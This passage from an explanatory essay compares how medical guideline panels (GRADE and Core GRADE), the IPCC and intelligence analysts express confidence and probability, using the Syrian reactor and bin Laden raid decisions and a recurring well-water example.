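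More worryingly, 302 of the 354 strong American recommendations on weak evidence favoured doing something, whereas three of the five situations in which GRADE allows such recommendations lead to advice against a treatment. This doesn't prove that panels are biased towards action, because guidelines may mostly cover treatments that doctors already have reason to use. But the pattern is hard to explain if panels make exceptions mainly to protect patients from possible harm.

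How panels work may be part of the explanation. Both American publishers distinguish recommendations based on evidence from those based on consensus among experts. Where evidence was weak, 58% of the consensus-based recommendations on heart disease were strong, compared with 38% of the evidence-based ones. For cancer, the figures were 32% and 27%. As Yao and colleagues point out, every panel has to interpret evidence and reach agreement, so calling a recommendation "consensus-based" is no reason to make it stronger.

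*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) reports interviews with members of WHO panels that had made strong recommendations on weak evidence. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were useful or feared that governments and doctors would ignore them. Others mentioned politics. Some were sure that a treatment worked even though they had rated the evidence as weak, and some didn't fully understand GRADE.

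Panels have some reason to fear that conditional advice will be ignored. Chong and colleagues cite research in which countries adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But if panels label advice "strong" to get attention, doctors can no longer use the label to tell which treatments suit nearly everyone and which they should discuss at length with patients.

A panel can reasonably be sure of a treatment even when the evidence for it is rated as low certainty. These ratings mainly reflect formal studies, and the panel may have other knowledge, just as people are sure without a formal study that Henry VIII had a spleen. The interviews suggest that this confidence was justified in some cases but not in others. A panel that relies on such knowledge should state it so that readers can judge it.

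### Does GRADE really keep the two apart?

For a review that only summarises research, the handbook defines certainty as how sure one can be that the estimated effect is close to the true one. For a guideline, it defines certainty as how sure one can be that the estimates are adequate to support a recommendation.

The second definition seems to make the rating of the evidence depend on the decision again. Taken literally, it also makes some of GRADE's own advice sound absurd, because a panel that makes a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence would be doubting that its estimates are adequate to support a recommendation.

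The idea behind the definition is reasonable, because whether an estimate is good enough depends on its use. A range of 0.03 to 0.30 for the chance of contamination is wide, but it is enough for the household to decide to boil the water, because the whole range is above the threshold. However, such a rating describes how robust a choice is, and readers who don't know which threshold the panel had in mind can't use it to judge the evidence.

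Newer guidance deals with this better. In 2025 the BMJ published a seven-part series on a simplified version called Core GRADE, led by Gordon Guyatt, one of the handbook's editors. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that 20 years of papers had left users with outdated, poorly organised guidance. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a stated threshold or within a stated range. The threshold can be zero or the smallest effect that patients would consider important.

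In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the best estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If reviewers want to know whether the drugs prevent any deaths, imprecision doesn't lower their rating of certainty in the evidence, because the whole interval shows fewer deaths. The same is true if the smallest reduction they consider important is five deaths per 1,000. If it is ten, they lower the rating because the interval includes smaller reductions.

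The evidence is the same in all three cases, so the rating still depends partly on a value judgement. But readers can now see that judgement and choose a different threshold if they disagree. Reviewers who want to avoid making it can usually set the threshold at zero, although if the estimate is close to zero, they still have to decide how small an effect must be to be unimportant.

The two scales also remain connected. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and that recommendations should be conditional when it is low, except in special circumstances. This makes sense if low certainty means that sensible patients will choose differently from one another, but less sense when nearly all of them would choose the same option despite the doubt, as with the well.

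Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) argue in *Going from evidence to recommendations* that GRADE doesn't specify how good evidence has to be to support a recommendation, or how to combine it with costs and patients' values. They also ask why a rating should drop by the same amount when patients know which treatment they are getting as when an industry sponsor may have influenced what gets reported.

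They are right that GRADE leaves a lot to judgement. But they assume that doctors wouldn't be comfortable with a treatment whose estimated effect will probably change. That assumption would rule out any recommendation based on low-grade evidence. Even when an estimate is likely to change, it may be unlikely to cross the threshold for acting. If a drug seems to save 50 lives per 1,000 and is worth using if it saves at least five, further research could halve the estimate without changing the advice.

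Panels could answer some of these criticisms by giving numbers for the values they assume. Andrews and colleagues describe an American panel on blood-thinning drugs that assumed typical patients would consider preventing one stroke as valuable as avoiding three serious stomach or intestinal bleeds. Suppose a drug prevents 10 strokes and causes 20 bleeds among 1,000 patients. On the panel's values the drug is worth taking, because preventing 10 strokes is as valuable as avoiding 30 bleeds. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke can see that the advice doesn't suit them.

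### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, assesses climate research but doesn't tell governments which policies to adopt. Its reports describe uncertainty on two scales, *likelihood* and *confidence*. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) reproduces the 2010 guidance that defines them, and the panel still used both scales in its 2021 report.

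Likelihood is the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. The guidance warns readers not to interpret confidence as a probability.

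The 2021 report uses both scales for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate is 3°C. It rates the true figure as likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence), virtually certain to be above 1.5°C (high confidence), and very likely to be below 5°C (medium confidence).

The first of these findings leaves up to a 34% chance that the figure is outside the range of 2.5 to 4°C. "High confidence" means the authors have good grounds for the word "likely", but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the figure is almost certainly within the range.

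The third finding matters most to anyone worried about extreme warming. It allows up to a 10% chance of a figure above 5°C, and it is stated with less confidence than the other two. On Hill's model, a planner with a great deal at stake might therefore decline to rely on it. The philosopher John Broome sides with the Bayesians and advises people who lack firm probabilities to use rough ones and keep using expected value.

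The guidance handles ignorance well by telling authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. They could use that phrase for the chance of drawing black from the urn with a million recorded draws, but for the urn that nobody has sampled, they would have to describe how limited the evidence is.

But the likelihood terms are too broad for some decisions. "Very unlikely" covers both 1% and 9%, and the household should boil its water at 9% but not at 1%. The guidance recommends giving a full distribution or a narrower range where there is enough information, which would avoid this problem. It also cites evidence that readers may interpret words such as "likely" differently when the consequences are serious. Readers who do this let the stakes change their estimate of the probability, but the stakes should affect only their decision.

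The rules for combining the scales can also confuse readers. Authors may omit the confidence level from a finding that includes a probability if their confidence is high or very high. A reader who doesn't know this rule could think such a finding is less secure than one marked "medium confidence". A finding with a confidence level but no probability is even harder to act on, because readers have nothing to compare with a threshold.

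### Three parts of analytic confidence

Spies and military planners have also used the word "confidence" ambiguously. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that this could have meant either that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that analysts thought it only about 60% likely but mostly agreed with each other. Hardly anyone asked which the agencies meant, although the answer could have affected the debate about invading.

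The agencies later told analysts to report probability and confidence separately. Their guidelines define confidence by several factors, including the number and quality of sources, gaps in knowledge and the chance of deception. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that some of these matter only indirectly. For example, one decisive source can be enough, so the number of sources is a poor measure of confidence. They propose dividing confidence into three parts.

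*Reliability of available evidence* is how far an estimate depends on evidence about the particular case rather than prior assumptions. A doctor might say that a patient probably doesn't have a rare disease only because few people have it, or because many tests found no sign of it. Both estimates could give the same probability, but the second is more reliable in this sense.

The *range of reasonable opinion* is how far well-informed people could disagree about the probability. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists, for instance, use detailed simulations that leave little room for personal assumptions, but different models still produce substantially different results.

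*Responsiveness to new information* is how much an estimate could change if analysts used the available time and resources to learn more. For example, any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by a given date is speculative, and experts will disagree about it. But further study probably won't change anyone's mind in time to matter, so there is little reason to wait for it.

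Friedman and Zeckhauser think each part affects a different aspect of a decision. Unreliable evidence raises ethical objections to harming people, disagreement makes a decision harder to defend politically, and responsiveness affects its timing. But responsiveness isn't quite the same as the value of information. The less sensitive water test, for example, could greatly change the household's credence without changing its choice. An adviser should therefore say whether new information could change the choice as well as the estimate.

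### Whether people can use the three parts

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their idea in 2016 on 223 national security professionals studying at the US National War College. Most were American military officers, and about a third came from civilian agencies. Each read three invented proposals: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot.

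Each proposal included a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. Participants also read whether analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed much, and whether more investigation could substantially change their assessment. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each of these at random. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether decision-makers should approve the proposal, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend to the public.

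Probability, disagreement and responsiveness all had statistically significant effects on support for acting. Reliability's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but reliability did affect other answers, particularly how hard the action would be to defend. As expected, responsiveness mattered most when participants considered whether to gather more information. Friedman and Zeckhauser hadn't predicted that disagreement would also have its largest effect on that question.

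| Average support for gathering more information | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when more investigation could change the assessment, whether or not the analysts disagreed. Disagreement also made them want to wait when more investigation probably couldn't change it. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a sensible process, but waiting in the second case is doubtful, because gathering information that won't change anyone's estimate only delays the decision. Participants may have hoped that the analysts would settle their differences by talking, or thought that open disagreement would make a failed operation harder to defend. Those would be better reasons to wait, but the experiment can't show whether participants had them in mind.

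Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the scenarios were also brief and artificial. They know of no real case in which officials discussed all three parts together, so the results show that professionals respond to this information when they get it, but not how much it would affect a real decision. The effect of reliability is also open to interpretation, because someone who reads "60%" and "little reliable evidence" may decide that the real probability is lower.

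A second experiment tested whether people with no special training could tell the three parts apart in their own forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people online and gave each 10 questions from a list of 20, such as how likely Hillary Clinton was to win the 2016 presidential election. Participants gave a probability for each question. They then rated on a five-point scale how far they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether their own answer could change substantially with further study.

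Participants gave all three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed by at least three points in 25% of cases. The differences also followed a pattern. When judging Clinton's chances, people tended to say that their evidence was unusually reliable and that they were unusually unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

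The pattern is good evidence that people understood the three statements differently, but it doesn't show that their ratings were accurate. To test that, researchers would have to see whether people who said their answers could change a lot changed them more after further study.

### A reactor in Syria and a compound in Pakistan

Two presidential decisions show how these judgements can lead to action on a less certain claim and restraint on a more certain one.

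| | Syrian reactor, 2007 | Osama bin Laden's suspected compound, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Virtually certain that the site was military | 60% to 95% that bin Laden was there |
| Agreement among analysts | Close | Wide differences |
| Prospect of learning more | Good | Poor |
| Risk from waiting | Small for the time being | The people inside might leave |
| Decision | No strike | Raid |

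In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar. In his memoir, Hayden says he had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But the agency couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for extracting weapons material from the fuel, so he reported that conclusion with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

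Friedman and Zeckhauser use the case to show that a high probability isn't always enough. But their account of the evidence is inconsistent. They first say that analysts had no reliable evidence of the site's military purpose, then later say that the evidence was more reliable than the evidence about bin Laden. This may be because analysts had good evidence of a reactor but poor evidence of a wider weapons programme.

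Bush's stated reason also depended on analysts' view that the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material. Even perfect evidence of its purpose wouldn't have made the threat imminent, so low confidence may have mattered less than Hayden's account suggests. Waiting was reasonable on either view because little would be lost by watching the site for longer.

In the autumn of 2010, intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked them to look for other ways to find out who was there. By the following spring, they had run out of practical methods without identifying the people inside. The longer Obama waited, the more likely the occupants were to move or discover the surveillance.

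Obama's advisers disagreed about the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods because of recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Averaging the two figures would have hidden the reason for the disagreement.

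Obama needed to decide who was right only if his threshold for acting lay between 60% and 95%. If a raid was worth its risks at 50%, both estimates supported it. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major part of the uncertainty that changed between autumn and spring was the prospect of learning more. That explains why Obama waited at first and then acted, although the evidence remained inconclusive. Their account relies heavily on Morell's memoir, and their account of the reactor relies heavily on Hayden's. Both men wrote years later, when they knew how events had turned out.

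### How each approach would describe the well

Suppose a household's credence of 0.10 rests on a neighbour's guess, other neighbours have guessed quite differently, and a laboratory could test the water. Reports based on the three approaches might look like this:

| Approach | Report | What the household would still need |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Boil the water (strong recommendation, very low certainty) | How likely contamination is |
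| Climate panel | Contamination is unlikely (low confidence) | A more exact probability and the losses on each side |
| Friedman and Zeckhauser | 10% chance of contamination, with little reliable evidence, wide disagreement, and a test that could change the estimate | The losses on each side |

Of the three, only GRADE gives the household a recommendation. It also indicates whether the advice would suit nearly everyone or depends on what each person values, but it doesn't give a probability that the advice is right. Someone for whom boiling is unusually difficult would have trouble working out whether to follow the advice.

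The climate panel's scales show how probable a finding is and how well supported that probability is, so the governments it advises can make their own decisions based on their different interests. But the scales combine evidence and agreement into a single level of confidence, so "medium confidence" could mean that experts agree on limited evidence or disagree about plenty of it. They also don't show whether waiting for more research would help.

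Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposal fills both of those gaps. It is the only one of the three that shows the household whether it could soon learn more. But it is not an established system, and it has no agreed standard for what counts as "little reliable evidence". It also doesn't include a recommendation, and the household can't tell whether 10% is high enough to act on without knowing the losses on each side.

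An adviser who knows the household's circumstances could combine the best parts of all three: "There's about a 10% chance that the well is contaminated, but that's only a neighbour's guess, and others disagree. A laboratory test could settle it. Until you have the result, boil the water, unless boiling is more than five times as much trouble as I've assumed."
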